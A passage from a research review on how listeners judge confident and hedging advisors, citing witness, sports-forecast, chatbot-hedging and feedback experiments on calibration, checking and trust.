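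| | Neither could have seen his face | 3.43 | 3.94 | 49% |

The confident witness lost credibility after the mistake and recovered most of it once participants knew about the twin. Credibility remained slightly but significantly below its starting point (4.07 against 4.38), which suggests that an error lowers credibility somewhat even when the speaker had every reason to be sure. MacCoun and colleagues found no such remaining loss. In the second version, the confident witness was right, but his credibility still fell below its starting point, and below the hesitant witness's, once participants knew that he could not have seen what he claimed to have seen.

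So the error itself seems to matter less than what it shows about the speaker's grounds. The probability example gives one reason. An error at 95% confidence counts heavily against an advisor because calibrated advisors seldom make one. But anyone would mistake a man for his identical twin, so that error doesn't help distinguish calibrated advisors from bluffers. Similarly, Pozzi and Mazzarella point out that a lucky guess is little evidence that the next answer will be right, and that it could easily have been wrong.

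Philosophers who study assertion have reached a similar view. Katherine Hawley held that trustworthy people keep their commitments and avoid making ones they can't keep. Pozzi and Mazzarella conclude that their participants cared more about avoiding such commitments. They also cite experiments by Markus Kneer, whose participants accepted false statements if the speaker had good evidence for them but rejected statements made on poor evidence.

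The lucky witness result calls for some caution. A man who confidently identifies a face he could not have seen may seem like a liar rather than someone with weak evidence, and listeners punish lying for its own sake. Participants also always learned last how well the witnesses could see, so this information was fresh in their minds and an obvious prompt to change their ratings.

The hesitant witness's ratings changed little in either version. He lost no credibility when his doubtful identification proved correct, although being unsure when he was right made him poorly calibrated too. Pozzi and Mazzarella explain this by commitment, since a speaker who commits weakly to a claim has little credibility to lose. Hedging is therefore a safe policy for an advisor who cares mainly about avoiding blame, but listeners may ignore correct advice because the advisor didn't sound sure of it.

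### When listeners can see the grounds in advance

Listeners often know something about the basis for a speaker's claim before they learn whether it was right. To study this, Lebensfeld had 752 people read the testimony of a witness to a purse theft. The witness had either seen the thief well or had a poor view because of distance, darkness or a face mask. She then identified a suspect with high or moderate confidence. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how likely the identification was to be accurate.

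Participants gave weight to the witness's confidence only when she had a good view. In that case, they rated the confident identification 6.5 and the moderately confident one 5.7. When she had a poor view, the ratings were 4.2 and 4.0, and the difference was not statistically significant.

Jurors who dismiss a confident witness because the street was dark may be ignoring good evidence. Lebensfeld notes that some researchers think a highly confident identification is very likely to be accurate even after a poor view, as long as the police collected it immediately and used a fair line-up. Listeners can care about a speaker's grounds for confidence and still misjudge how good those grounds are.

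Lebensfeld's main aim was to test whether evidence of good calibration would help the confident witness who had a poor view. Participants learned that the witness had been right about the weather and the street corner, which she was sure of, and wrong about what she had done earlier that evening, which she was "not sure of". By the reasoning of the earlier experiments, this should have shown that her confidence was a good guide to her accuracy. But all the witnesses seemed a little more accurate afterwards, and the confident witness with a poor view did not benefit more than the others.

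The test failed because participants did not come to see the witness as well calibrated. On average, they rated her slightly more overconfident than before. Lebensfeld suggests that people may penalise a highly confident witness for any mistake, including one the witness had hedged. The result can't settle whether perceived calibration explains how people judge witnesses with a poor view, but it raises doubt about how closely listeners follow calibration. It is easier to notice that someone was sure and wrong than to give them credit for being unsure when they should have been.

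### Children and distracted adults

Children's judgments suggest that comparing confidence with accuracy takes some effort. *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration* (Tenney et al., 2011) reports four experiments with adults and with children aged five and six. In one story, two witnesses disagreed about who had hit a ball through a window. One was sure it was Tyler, and the other was sure it was Kenny. Both were sure that the day had been sunny. One was sure that the ball was red, while the other thought that "maybe" it was blue.

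At first, adults and children both believed the witness who was sure of everything. They then learned that the day had been sunny and the ball white, so both witnesses had been wrong about the ball's colour. Adults switched to the witness who had been unsure about the colour, but children did not. Children also failed to take calibration into account in a follow-up experiment on learning new words. Adults who had to do a second task at the same time believed the more confident witness, as the children had. So people who can use evidence about calibration may still go by confidence alone when they are busy or distracted.

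Other researchers have found that children notice unjustified confidence earlier if the comparison is easier. Birch, Severson and Baimel (2020), in *Children's understanding of when a person's confidence and hesitancy is a cue*, showed 84 children aged four to eight a video in which two women confidently named the picture inside each of four covered boxes, though only one had looked inside. Later, both women confidently named unfamiliar animals, and the children chose whose name to believe or whom to ask. They favoured the woman who had looked in the boxes on 58% of trials, compared with 50% expected from guessing, and 73% of them said she was smarter.

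The children's preference was small but reliable, and it appeared even among the four-year-olds. Birch and colleagues suggest two reasons why the children in the ball story did worse. Those children saw only one confident mistake, whereas the box videos showed unjustified confidence four times. They also had to reinterpret a statement after learning it was false, while children watching the videos could see at once that one woman had no basis for her answer.

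Children found justified doubt harder to recognise. In another experiment by Birch and colleagues, both women were hesitant, but only one had looked in the boxes. The 76 children, aged five to eight, showed no preference for the woman who hadn't looked and so had good reason to hesitate. Birch and colleagues also describe a study by Kominsky and colleagues in which one person gave an exact figure for the number of leaves on all the trees in the world, and another said that nobody could know. Only participants older than about nine chose the second person as the better expert.

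Even some preschoolers trust a speaker's record of accuracy over confidence when the two conflict. In *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before*, one speaker confidently made false statements, such as that whales live in the ground, while another hesitantly made true ones. Children up to about five years and one month then split evenly between the two speakers, while older ones sided with the confident speaker on only 32% of trials. Neither speaker was well calibrated, so this shows that children learn to weigh accuracy above confidence, but not that they can compare a speaker's confidence with their accuracy.

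### One error, with the answer supplied

Most of this evidence comes from vignettes, short written accounts of fictional people. Sah and colleagues point out that the testimony in Tenney's and MacCoun's experiments was hypothetical and that participants had easy access to evidence of calibration. Participants usually rated credibility or said whom they believed, and did not have to act on the advice with money or health at stake. Pozzi and Mazzarella add that accuracy and evidence are unusually important in a courtroom, so the penalties for error may be different in ordinary conversation.

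The researchers also told participants the truth, so they did not have to look up the weather or find the security footage, and they had no reason to doubt what they learned. Outside these experiments, someone who follows a doctor's advice and recovers may never know whether the advice was right. A client who loses money on a confident tip may hear from the advisor that nobody could have foreseen the fall in price, and unlike the participants who read about the twin, the client has only the advisor's word for it.

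Penalties for a single error can also be unfair to good advisors. An advisor who is right 95% of the time when 95% sure still has a 64% chance of making at least one error in twenty such claims. Listeners who abandon advisors after one confident error will therefore eventually abandon most of the calibrated ones. A listener who keeps a record can do better. In the example with the calibrated advisor and the bluffer, nineteen correct answers and one error at 95% leave odds of more than 700 to 1 that the advisor is calibrated. But participants learned the truth about only two or three of each mock witness's statements, so they could not tell an overconfident witness from an unlucky one.

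## The case that people accept uncertain advice from a confident advisor

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman wrote in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* that people and organisations do not want an unbiased appreciation of uncertainty. If he is right, an honest advisor with doubts must choose between admitting them and being believed. Some researchers think advisors can partly avoid this choice, because listeners dislike a hesitant advisor but accept uncertain advice, meaning advice that leaves the outcome open.

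### Separating the advisor's manner from the advice

The mock witnesses who admitted doubt were both hesitant and uncertain, so those experiments could not show whether listeners disliked the hesitancy or the uncertainty. Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, varied the two separately in 11 studies with 4,806 participants. In most of the studies, people predicted the results of professional basketball or baseball games, received advice, and rated it. The advice was always good because it came from betting markets with well-calibrated odds. Each piece came from a different person, so participants had little to judge it by except the wording.

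Some advisors opened with "I am not sure, but" and others did not. Independently of this, some made a flat prediction, while others gave a probability or a range, or said that one team was "more likely" to win. Participants rated how persuasive the advice was and how knowledgeable, competent, credible and trustworthy the advisor seemed. The table gives examples of the wording and the results, as reported in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) and an economist's blog post, *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022).

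| What the advisor said | How participants rated it |
|---|---|
| "I am not sure, but I think that the Chicago Cubs will win" | Worse than advice without the opening |
| "I am very confident that…" | Better than advice without the opening |
| "There is a 57 percent chance that the Chicago Cubs will win" | Better than "The Chicago Cubs will win" |
| "I am X% confident that…" | The same as a flat prediction |
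| "The Chicago Cubs are more likely to win" | No worse than a flat prediction |
| "The Bucks and the Cavaliers will score between 197 and 217 points" | No worse than a single figure |
| The team "will probably win" | Worse than a flat prediction |

Gaertig and Simmons report that the advisor's confidence had a large effect. Uncertainty in the advice either improved the ratings or made no difference to them, except when the advisor said "probably". When participants made their own predictions, they were no less likely to follow uncertain advice than certain advice.

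In two further studies, participants chose between two advisors. When one made a flat prediction and the other gave an approximate chance, using the word "about", most participants chose the advisor who gave the chance: 82.4% when that was the second advisor and 83.8% when it was the first.

The result makes sense for sport. Anyone who follows baseball knows that nobody can be sure of a single game, since a team with a 57% chance of winning still loses 43% of the time. An advisor who claims to be sure may seem not to understand the question.

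The exception for "probably" is harder to explain, because the word means much the same as "more likely", which participants did not mind. Listeners may hear "probably" as a sign of the advisor's own doubt and "more likely" as a description of the teams. The results for percentages fit this explanation, since "There is a 57% chance" beat a flat prediction and "I am 57% confident" did not. But the explanation is a guess, and it may be harder to tell a hesitant advisor from uncertain advice in conversation than in the experiments.

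### Advice with a range around it

*Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice* (2023), a later paper by Gaertig and Simmons, examines whether people act on uncertain advice. In 12 studies, 17,615 participants first made their own numerical prediction and then saw a best guess from a statistical model or a human advisor. For some participants, the guess came with a confidence interval, a range with a stated chance of containing the true answer. For example, the model might predict 45 total points in a football game, with a 75% chance that the total would fall between 30 and 60. In most of the studies, participants then chose whether to submit their own prediction or the advisor's, and earned a bonus for accuracy.

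Participants followed the advice more often when it came with an interval in 11 of the 12 studies. The difference was statistically significant in seven, but it was usually small. In the sports studies, people were about 3 percentage points more likely to choose the advisor's guess when it had an interval, and most still preferred their own guess, even though good advice was more accurate than theirs. In a study on the number of deaths from COVID-19, the weight of advice was 0.48 without an interval and 0.52 with one.

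Part of the gain may have little to do with how people see the advisor. Listeners can use an interval to judge whether their own guess is plausible, and Gaertig and Simmons found that intervals made the most difference to people whose guess fell outside them. The table shows four of the studies. The COVID-19 figures are weights of advice, and the others are the share of choices in which participants took the advisor's guess.

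| Prediction | Own guess inside the interval: advice without interval | Own guess inside the interval: advice with interval | Own guess outside the interval: advice without interval | Own guess outside the interval: advice with interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points in football games | 23.6% | 26.5% | 56.2% | 60.5% |
| Hits in baseball games (random advice) | 26.2% | 28.0% | 45.8% | 58.8% |
| COVID-19 deaths | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
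| Survey answers (95% interval) | 31.7% | 28.2% | 36.3% | 46.3% |

In the COVID-19 study, people whose own guess fell inside the interval gave the advice less weight when they could see the interval, presumably because it reassured them about their guess. But intervals seem to have improved people's opinion of the advice. In the survey study, participants rated the accuracy of the same best guess 5.37 out of 9 when it stood alone and 5.77 when it came with a 95% interval.

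Listeners paid little attention to how much uncertainty an advisor expressed. In the survey study, a 75% interval and a wider 95% interval had almost the same effect. Gaertig and Simmons suggest that people mainly value a sign that the advisor has taken uncertainty into account. An advisor can easily fake that sign. In the baseball study with random advice, the advisor's guesses were random numbers between 13 and 26 hits and were less accurate than participants' own. Adding an interval still raised the share of participants who chose the advisor's guess from 31.1% to 35.4%.

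Seeing the advisor's record did not change the effect either. In three of the baseball studies, some participants first saw the advisor's predictions for 15 earlier games beside the results. A 90% interval should miss one or two games in 15, but these participants responded to intervals much as the others did. However, they had not risked anything on the earlier predictions, and Gaertig and Simmons say the result could be different when people follow or reject advice and then learn the outcome.

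### Questions with a known answer

Nobody can know the result of a ball game in advance, so a listener can attribute an advisor's doubt to the game. But doctors can look up the usual starting dose of a drug, so a doctor who gives a 57% chance that it is 100 milligrams is admitting to not knowing it. The uncertainty in this advice is the advisor's own, so the distinction between uncertain advice and an uncertain advisor may not hold for such questions.

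Gaertig and Simmons acknowledge that all their tasks involved inherently uncertain outcomes, and that people may tolerate less uncertainty in medical decisions. Their survey study comes closest to a factual question. Participants estimated how many of 100 people had given a particular answer in an earlier survey, such as preferring politics to sports, so the correct number already existed. Adding an interval to the advice raised the share of participants who chose the advisor's guess from 34.8% to about 41%. But the advisor was just another person who had made predictions, and participants had no reason to think this person should have known the number.

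Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) provide a more direct test in *I'm Not Sure, But*. They asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions with established answers that most people would not know. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which got four of the eight right. For one group, the engine never hedged. For the other two, it hedged half of its answers, either in the first person (such as "I'm not sure, but") or impersonally (such as "It's not clear, but"). It hedged both right and wrong answers.

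| Measure | No hedges | "I'm not sure, but…" | "It's not clear, but…" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who agreed with the answer | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Confidence in the engine's answers (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 |
| Belief that the engine was trustworthy (1 to 5) | 3.90 | 3.86 | 4.00 |
| Willingness to use the engine (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |

First-person hedges significantly lowered agreement, confidence in the answers and willingness to use the engine, while impersonal hedges did not significantly lower any of the three. This is what one would expect if people object to a hesitant advisor but accept uncertain advice, even when the question has a settled answer. However, the two kinds of hedge differed significantly only on willingness to use the engine, so the evidence that people treat them differently is weaker than the table suggests.

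People were also less likely to accept answers that came with an impersonal hedge. They agreed with 70.9% of those, compared with 84.7% of the same engine's unhedged answers, and were less confident in the hedged ones. In the sports studies, by contrast, uncertain advice was as persuasive as certain advice. On a factual question, an advisor may be able to admit doubt and keep the listener's goodwill, but the listener will take the doubt as a reason not to rely on that answer, as a calibrated advisor should want.

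The phrase "It's not clear" is also vague, and the best results in the sports studies came from exact probabilities. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) tested stated uncertainty on questions with known answers. In it, 5,151 American adults each saw a chatbot's answer to one question, about caring for a snake plant, a simple physics calculation or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some answers came with a high or low confidence rating, given as a label, a percentage (85% or 30%) or a sentence about how far the sources agreed. The study had no hesitant chatbot, so it did not test the full distinction between uncertain advice and an unconfident advisor. People rated low-confidence answers slightly less accurate than high-confidence ones, 3.62 compared with 3.77 out of 5. Answers with percentages got the lowest initial trust of any format, but the differences were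 small, and only those from plain labels and from a list of sources were significant.

Warren and colleagues' interviews with eight chatbot users suggest why percentages did so poorly. Some users took a percentage as the probability that the answer was correct, while others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked. "A 57% chance that the Cubs will win" is hard to misread in these ways because the listener knows which event the number refers to.

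Other recent AI experiments had mixed results. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people had the least confidence in an AI assistant's answers when it showed no uncertainty (3.24 out of 5), and the most when it showed uncertainty about individual relations within its reasoning (3.52). But in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people working on a puzzle with an AI partner accepted 59% of its wrong steps when it did not hedge them and 34% when it did. Hedging also lowered their estimates of how likely those steps were to be correct by 17 points. Hedging only the wrong steps had no significant effect on how often people accepted the correct ones.

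The claim that people accept uncertain advice is well supported for events that everyone knows to be uncertain, but only partly supported for factual questions. For those, impersonal wording seems to protect the advisor's standing better than "I'm not sure", but people do discount the answer, and exact percentages have not shown the advantage they had in sport.

### Whether an advisor can be calibrated for free

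If listeners accept precisely stated uncertainty, an advisor can avoid the penalty for a confident error without losing their initial approval. Suppose an advisor predicts 100 games, each with a 57% favourite. If the advisor says each time that the favourite will win, about 43 of those predictions will be wrong. If the advisor gives the favourite a 57% chance each time, no single result will prove the advice wrong, and participants in the 2018 studies rated such advice more highly to begin with. The witness experiments would then exaggerate how much advisors lose by being honest about their doubt, because the witnesses could express doubt only by sounding unsure.

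Confident advisors may likewise owe some of their advantage to their manner and not to exaggerated claims. But manner cannot explain why Price and Stone's students preferred the extreme advisor, because both advisors in those experiments stated probabilities. In a laboratory study, Gaertig and Simmons similarly found that people's preference for uncertain over certain advice was greater when the stated probability was higher. People who prefer "95%" to "it will happen" may also prefer it to "60%".

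Gaertig and Simmons conclude that advisors have no realistic incentive to be overconfident. Their results support this for an advisor choosing between an honest probability and a definite prediction, but an advisor can also exaggerate the probability. A financial planner who thinks a stock has a 70% chance of rising may lose nothing by saying so instead of promising that it will rise. Saying "95%" might still win more clients and would sound just as open about the risk.

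## Whether people check advice, and what they do when they cannot

A financial planner who forecasts a 95% chance when the honest figure is 70% benefits only while clients don't compare the forecasts with the results. Price and Stone's students could make that comparison and still preferred the advisor who exaggerated, whereas people who read mock testimony turned against a confident witness after one error. Sah and colleagues tested whether ease of checking explains the difference by varying the advisor's confidence, the advisor's accuracy and the listener's access to the truth in one design.

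### When the truth is free

In the first study, 184 people, over 90% of them students, guessed people's weights from photographs. Each had one advisor, who said they were either about 95% or about 30% sure and whose first five pieces of advice were either all right or all wrong. After each of these, participants saw the person's real weight. To test how much influence the advisor had kept, the next five photographs came with correct advice but no stated confidence and no feedback. Participants then rated the advisor's credibility from 1 to 5. The table also shows the ratings from a group in the second study who learned each time how accurate the advice had been.

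| Advisor | Credibility, first study | Credibility, second study (free feedback) |
|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 4.00 | 4.41 |
| Unconfident and right | 3.67 | 4.27 |
| Unconfident and wrong | 2.84 | 2.98 |
| Confident and wrong | 2.23 | 2.39 |

Advisors who were confident but wrong got the lowest ratings in both studies, as the calibration hypothesis predicts. Confidence had no significant effect overall, because it raised ratings for advisors who were right and lowered them for those who were wrong.

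Listeners penalized underconfidence much less than overconfidence. A calibrated advisor who is 95% sure each time has about a three in ten million chance of being wrong five times in a row, while one who is 30% sure has about a one in 400 chance of being right five times in a row. Participants therefore had strong evidence that both the confident, wrong advisor and the unconfident, right advisor were poorly calibrated. Yet the unconfident advisor lost only a third of a point in the first study and no significant amount in the second. Being right mattered most, and the results support the calibration hypothesis mainly for overconfidence.

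In the first study, people gave advice an average weight of 0.84 when the advisor had been right and 0.54 when the advisor had been wrong. The advisor's confidence made no significant difference to either figure. A confident advisor who made mistakes lost more credibility than a hesitant one who did, but not measurably more influence.

### When feedback is missing or costs money

The second study had 377 participants, again mostly students, and five photographs. One group got free feedback on the advisor's accuracy after each photograph, and another got none. A third group could buy feedback before each photograph for one lottery ticket. An excellent guess earned at most two tickets. The table shows the weight of advice in each group.

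| Feedback | Confident advisors | Unconfident advisors | Advisors who were right | Advisors who were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| For sale | 0.77 | 0.54 | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Without feedback, participants adopted almost everything a confident advisor told them, and wrong advisors had as much influence as right ones. Participants also rated confident advisors as more credible (3.54 versus 3.20). The confidence heuristic and the presumption of calibration both predict this, so the result cannot show which one participants were using.

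Participants rated the confident advisor who was always right as less credible when they could not see the advisor's record, but they followed the advice about as closely. The credibility rating was 4.41 with the record and 3.54 without it. The two ratings should have been about the same if participants had fully presumed that the confidence was justified. The weight of advice was 0.84 with the record and 0.89 without it.

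Sah and colleagues suggest that ratings capture what people consciously think, while the revisions may also reflect influences they are unaware of. A simpler possibility is that following an advisor they only half trusted was the participants' best option, since they had little else to go on and knew that the advisor had seen a full-body photograph.

### How confidence discourages checking

Of the participants who could buy feedback, 44% did so at least once, and on average they bought it for about 22% of the photographs. Those with an unconfident advisor bought it an average of 1.58 times out of five, compared with 0.63 times for those with a confident advisor. The advisor's accuracy had no effect on how often they bought it.

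An advisor loses credibility for a confident error only if listeners find out about it, and confidence makes them less likely to check. In the study, 53% of the people with an unconfident advisor bought feedback at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident one. The ratings from the other two groups give a rough idea of how much this could matter, if we assume that listeners who check rate a wrong advisor as the free-feedback group did, and that those who don't check rate the advisor as the group without feedback did.

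| Wrong advisor | Rating from listeners who check | Rating from listeners who don't | Average if 53% check | Average at the actual rate of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 2.39 | 3.54 | 2.93 | 3.14 (35% check) |
| Unconfident | 2.98 | 3.20 | 3.08 | 3.08 (53% check) |

If listeners checked both advisors equally often, the confident one would have the lower average rating. Because they check the confident one less, that advisor's average is slightly higher. The figures are only illustrative, since people who declined to buy feedback gave lower ratings than people who had no chance to buy it. Among people who could buy feedback, the advisor's confidence had no significant effect on credibility.

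Among people who never bought feedback, confident advisors had more influence than unconfident ones (the weight of advice was 0.83 and 0.42), although these participants rated their advisors as not very credible, at just under 3 out of 5. Among those who bought feedback, confidence made no difference (0.67 and 0.68), and advisors who were right had far more influence than those who were wrong (0.91 and 0.50). Participants chose whether to buy, so buyers and non-buyers may have differed in other ways, such as how much they cared about the prize.

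Declining to buy feedback could have been reasonable. Feedback on all five photographs would have cost half the maximum winnings. It also arrived after the final estimate, so it could help only with later photographs, and feedback on the last one could not help at all. Someone who takes an advisor's confidence at face value also has little reason to pay to check advice that seems 95% certain to be right.

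But that reasoning assumes the confidence is honest, which is what a check would test. In the earlier example of the calibrated advisor and the bluffer, an error at 95% confidence raised the odds of a bluffer eightfold, while an error at 60% left them unchanged. A listener who wants to know whether an advisor exaggerates should therefore check the confident claims. Checking the doubtful claims makes more sense for a listener who wants to avoid acting on a wrong answer, but feedback that came after the final estimate could not help with that.

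Research on AI assistants has found similar but less consistent patterns. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people who already trusted chatbots were less likely to check a chatbot's answers against other sources. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) cites an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which phrases such as "I'm not sure" made users more likely to verify an answer themselves. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, however, users who saw uncertainty marked on individual relations in an assistant's reasoning clicked on fewer source links than users who saw no such marks. The marks may have reassured them that the assistant had already done the checking.

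### How far the photograph experiments generalise

Sah and colleagues' participants were nearly all young, and they received advice on only five or ten photographs. The advisors were either right every time or wrong every time during the trials with feedback, and their confidence was either very high or very low. Real advisors usually have mixed records and exaggerate less. The experiments therefore show only that listeners can recognise gross overconfidence when someone gives them the evidence.

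The overconfidence in Price and Stone's experiments was subtler. Sah and colleagues report that both financial advisors were right about 18 of the 24 stocks, and that the overconfident one added 15 percentage points to the other's figure. If the moderate advisor gave a stock a 65% chance of rising, the overconfident one gave it 80%. When the stock rose, as it usually did, the overconfident advisor looked closer to the truth. The students saw the outcomes without having to pay. But they made no forecasts of their own and had no money at stake, so they had less reason to study the records. Sah and colleagues conclude that moderate overconfidence may increase an advisor's influence as long as listeners don't notice it.

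### Judging an advisor by one's own opinions

People often have to judge advisors without learning who was right. Pescetelli and Yeung (2020), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, propose that listeners then use their own opinions in place of outcome feedback. Listeners trust an advisor more after the advisor agrees with something they are sure of, and less after the advisor contradicts it. Both effects are weaker when the listener is unsure.

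This can be a sound method. On a yes-or-no question, a listener and an advisor agree if they are both right or both wrong. If the listener is right with probability *a* and the advisor with probability *b*, and they make their mistakes independently, then

chance of agreement = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

A listener who is right 70% of the time will agree with an 80%-accurate advisor on 62% of questions and with a 60%-accurate advisor on 54%. The 20-point difference in accuracy produces only an 8-point difference in agreement, so it takes many questions to notice. A listener who is only guessing agrees with every advisor half the time, and so learns nothing about which is better.

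Agreement is more informative when listeners take their own confidence into account. If a listener is 95% sure of an answer and the advisor disagrees, the advisor has only a 5% chance of being right from the listener's point of view. If the listener is 55% sure, the chance is 45%. When the listener's confidence is justified, disagreement with a confident opinion is almost as informative as being told that the advisor was wrong.

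Pescetelli and Yeung tested this with 46 people who judged which of two briefly shown boxes contained more dots. The experimenters adjusted the difficulty to keep each person right about 71% of the time. Four advisors each gave opinions on 100 trials. Two were right 80% of the time and two 60%. In each pair, one advisor was always right after saying "I'm sure", while the other said it as often when wrong as when right. Half the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the other half got no feedback on individual answers.

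Participants gave higher ratings to advisors who were more accurate and to those whose confidence was a better guide to whether they were right, and followed their advice more. Feedback made no significant difference to either preference. Without feedback, the differences in ratings narrowly missed statistical significance, but participants clearly followed these advisors more. With only 23 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a real advantage of feedback. Still, participants evidently learned something about which advisors to trust without anyone telling them the correct answers.

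### When agreement misleads

The method fails if the listener and the advisor tend to make the same mistakes, as they may if they read the same news or share the same assumptions. In a second experiment with another 46 people, Pescetelli and Yeung separated agreement from accuracy. Advisors agreed with the participant either 80% or 60% of the time and, independently, were right either 80% or 60% of the time. Without feedback, participants rated advisors who agreed more often as more competent, and accuracy had no significant effect on the ratings. Accuracy had a modest effect on how much advisors influenced participants, but agreement had a larger one. Even participants who got feedback on every trial gave somewhat higher ratings to advisors who agreed more often than to equally accurate advisors who agreed less.

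Pescetelli and Yeung's third experiment, with 48 people, tested the role of participants' confidence in their own answers. All the advisors were right 70% of the time and agreed with participants equally often, but one tended to agree when participants were sure, and another when they were unsure. The advisor who agreed when they were unsure was more useful, because people need little help with answers they are already sure of. Participants who got feedback rated this advisor above the one who agreed when they were sure. Participants who got no feedback rated the advisor who agreed with their confident answers highest, although the lead over the more useful advisor was not statistically significant.

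Luo, Zhang and Pan (2025) found in *Do we advise as one likes?* that advisors also tend to shift their advice towards the listener's opinion, even when this makes it less accurate. In two of their studies, the advisors whose learning from feedback was most biased towards what they already expected gave advice closest to the listener's opinion. They were also slower to change when listeners preferred advice that differed from the listeners' own views. A listener who judges such an advisor by agreement is therefore partly relying on their own opinion.

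People who trust advisors for agreeing with them may also choose to hear from them. *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy* (Jaquiery and Yeung, 2024) reports nine online experiments, with 360 people in the final analysis. Participants got to know two advisors, then chose which one to hear from on each question. Some judged dots, as before, and others dated historical events. The table shows how often participants picked the first advisor named in each row.

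| Choice | Dots, no feedback | Dates, no feedback | Dates, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate over less accurate | 57% | 45% (not significant) | 67% |
| More agreeing over less agreeing | 61% | 63% | 52% (not significant) |
| Accurate over agreeing | 54% (not significant) | 49% (not significant) | 83% |

Without feedback, participants favoured the advisor who agreed with them more, and in the dates task they could not tell the more accurate advisor from the less accurate one. In that task they had only 15 questions with each advisor and answered about 59% of questions correctly. By the formula above, the two advisors' agreement rates should have differed by about 4 percentage points, which is too small a difference to detect in 15 questions.

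The last row is evidence that people don't always choose advisors who tell them what they already think. Without feedback, participants had no overall preference between an accurate advisor and a merely agreeable one. Some nearly always chose the accurate advisor, and others the agreeable one. With feedback, participants chose the accurate advisor 83% of the time, the strongest preference in any of the nine experiments.

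### Trust that survives feedback

Feedback does not always correct a favourable first impression. Leong and Zaki (2017), in *Unrealistic Optimism in Advice Taking*, had 26 people watch three financial advisors predict whether a fictional stock would rise or fall. The advisors were right 75%, 50% and 25% of the time. Before each prediction, participants bet on whether it would be correct, then saw the result. They did this 36 times for each advisor.

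Participants learned which advisor was best and which was worst. But they bet on the 50% advisor 67% of the time, even though that advisor was no more accurate than a coin toss. When they later forecast another stock themselves, they followed this advisor's recommendations 68% of the time, which cost them money. At the end, they estimated that the advisor had been right 58% of the time.

Leong and Zaki compared two models of how participants learned. In one, people update their beliefs by the rules of probability. In the other, they partly explain away results that contradict what they expect. The second model fitted 19 of 26 participants better. Both models fitted best if people started out optimistic, expecting an average of about 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 means the advisor does no better than chance.

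In the biased model, the discount depends on how far the listener's opinion of the advisor is from 0.5. For a listener who puts the advisor at 0.8, the discount is 0.3, so an error counts 70% as an error and 30% as if the advisor had been right. Suppose this listener is deciding whether the advisor is a better one, who is right 75% of the time, or a worse one, who is right only half the time. After an error, an unbiased listener would double the odds that the advisor is the worse one, because the worse advisor is wrong twice as often (50% compared with 25%). The biased listener raises those odds by only a quarter, because the chance of an error from the better advisor counts as 0.7 × 25% + 0.3 × 75%, or 40%. A correct prediction still raises the odds that the advisor is the better one by half. After one success and one failure, the typical record of an advisor who is guessing, this listener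 therefore thinks slightly better of the advisor than before.

With an opinion near 0.6, the discount is smaller, and trust in an advisor who is guessing fades slowly instead of growing. In Leong and Zaki's simulations, after about 20 predictions the unbiased learner no longer favoured the advisor who was right 50% of the time, while the biased learner remained optimistic.

Both the optimistic start and the biased learning seem necessary. In a second experiment, 30 people saw invented star ratings for four advisors, including one with three stars and one with two. Both of these advisors were right half the time, but participants bet on the three-star advisor 76% of the time and the two-star advisor 42% of the time. Their first impression of the two-star advisor was fairly accurate, so they ended up correctly estimating that this advisor was right 50% of the time.

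None of these advisors said how confident they were, so the experiments don't show that a confident manner has the same lasting effect as three stars. It plausibly could, because confident advisors made a better impression on Sah and colleagues' participants when there was no feedback. But those who got free feedback rated the confident advisor who was always wrong least credible. Leong and Zaki's participants also learned that the advisor who was right only 25% of the time gave bad advice. Biased learning probably protects advisors with mediocre records more than those who are consistently wrong.

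People also judge the same result differently depending on whether a person or an algorithm predicted it. In *The Behavioral and Neural Mechanisms Underlying the Tracking of Expertise* (Boorman, O'Doherty and colleagues, 2013), participants gave people more credit than algorithms for being right, and blamed them less for being wrong, when the prediction matched the one the participant would probably have made. *Epistemic spillovers* also found that learning about other people's political views makes it harder to assess and use their expertise on nonpolitical matters.

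Pooling many people's opinions does not necessarily remove these biases. In Leong and Zaki's third experiment, 86 people rated the advisors from one to five stars after seeing their records, and gave the 50% advisor an average of 2.97. A second group of 92 people saw these averages before they began, and bet on that advisor 65% of the time, compared with 58% in the first group. The second group had picked up the first group's optimism from the ratings, and their own experience did not correct it.

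In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Leong and Zaki recommend publishing figures on advisors' past performance so that people need not rely on hearsay and general impressions. Accuracy figures alone would help people choose between advisors, but detecting overconfidence would also require a record of how sure each advisor claimed to be each time.

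## Whether an overconfident advisor can be held to the claim

A record of how sure advisors said they were helps only with those who said so. Many people convey confidence through voice and posture without saying how sure they are, and listeners do not always turn against them when the results are poor. Kennedy, Anderson and Moore found this in the three studies of *When overconfidence is revealed to others*, which are the evidence hardest to reconcile with the calibration hypothesis.

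### Status after the scores are known

Groups in the earlier status studies had little chance to discover anyone's real ability, so Kennedy and colleagues studied status in two phases. In the first, group members did not know whether a person's confidence was justified. In the second, they had clear, objective information about how well that person had done on the task.

In these studies, overconfidence meant overplacement, or ranking oneself too high. Some measured overplacement as it arose naturally in groups, while others used people who acted confident through tone of voice and posture.

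The two phases make it possible to calculate net status, which is the status an overconfident person gains before the truth comes out minus what they lose afterwards. A net loss would count against the theory that people become overconfident because it brings status. In all three studies, group members still viewed people positively after learning they had been overconfident. Overconfident people had no less status than people who had judged themselves accurately.

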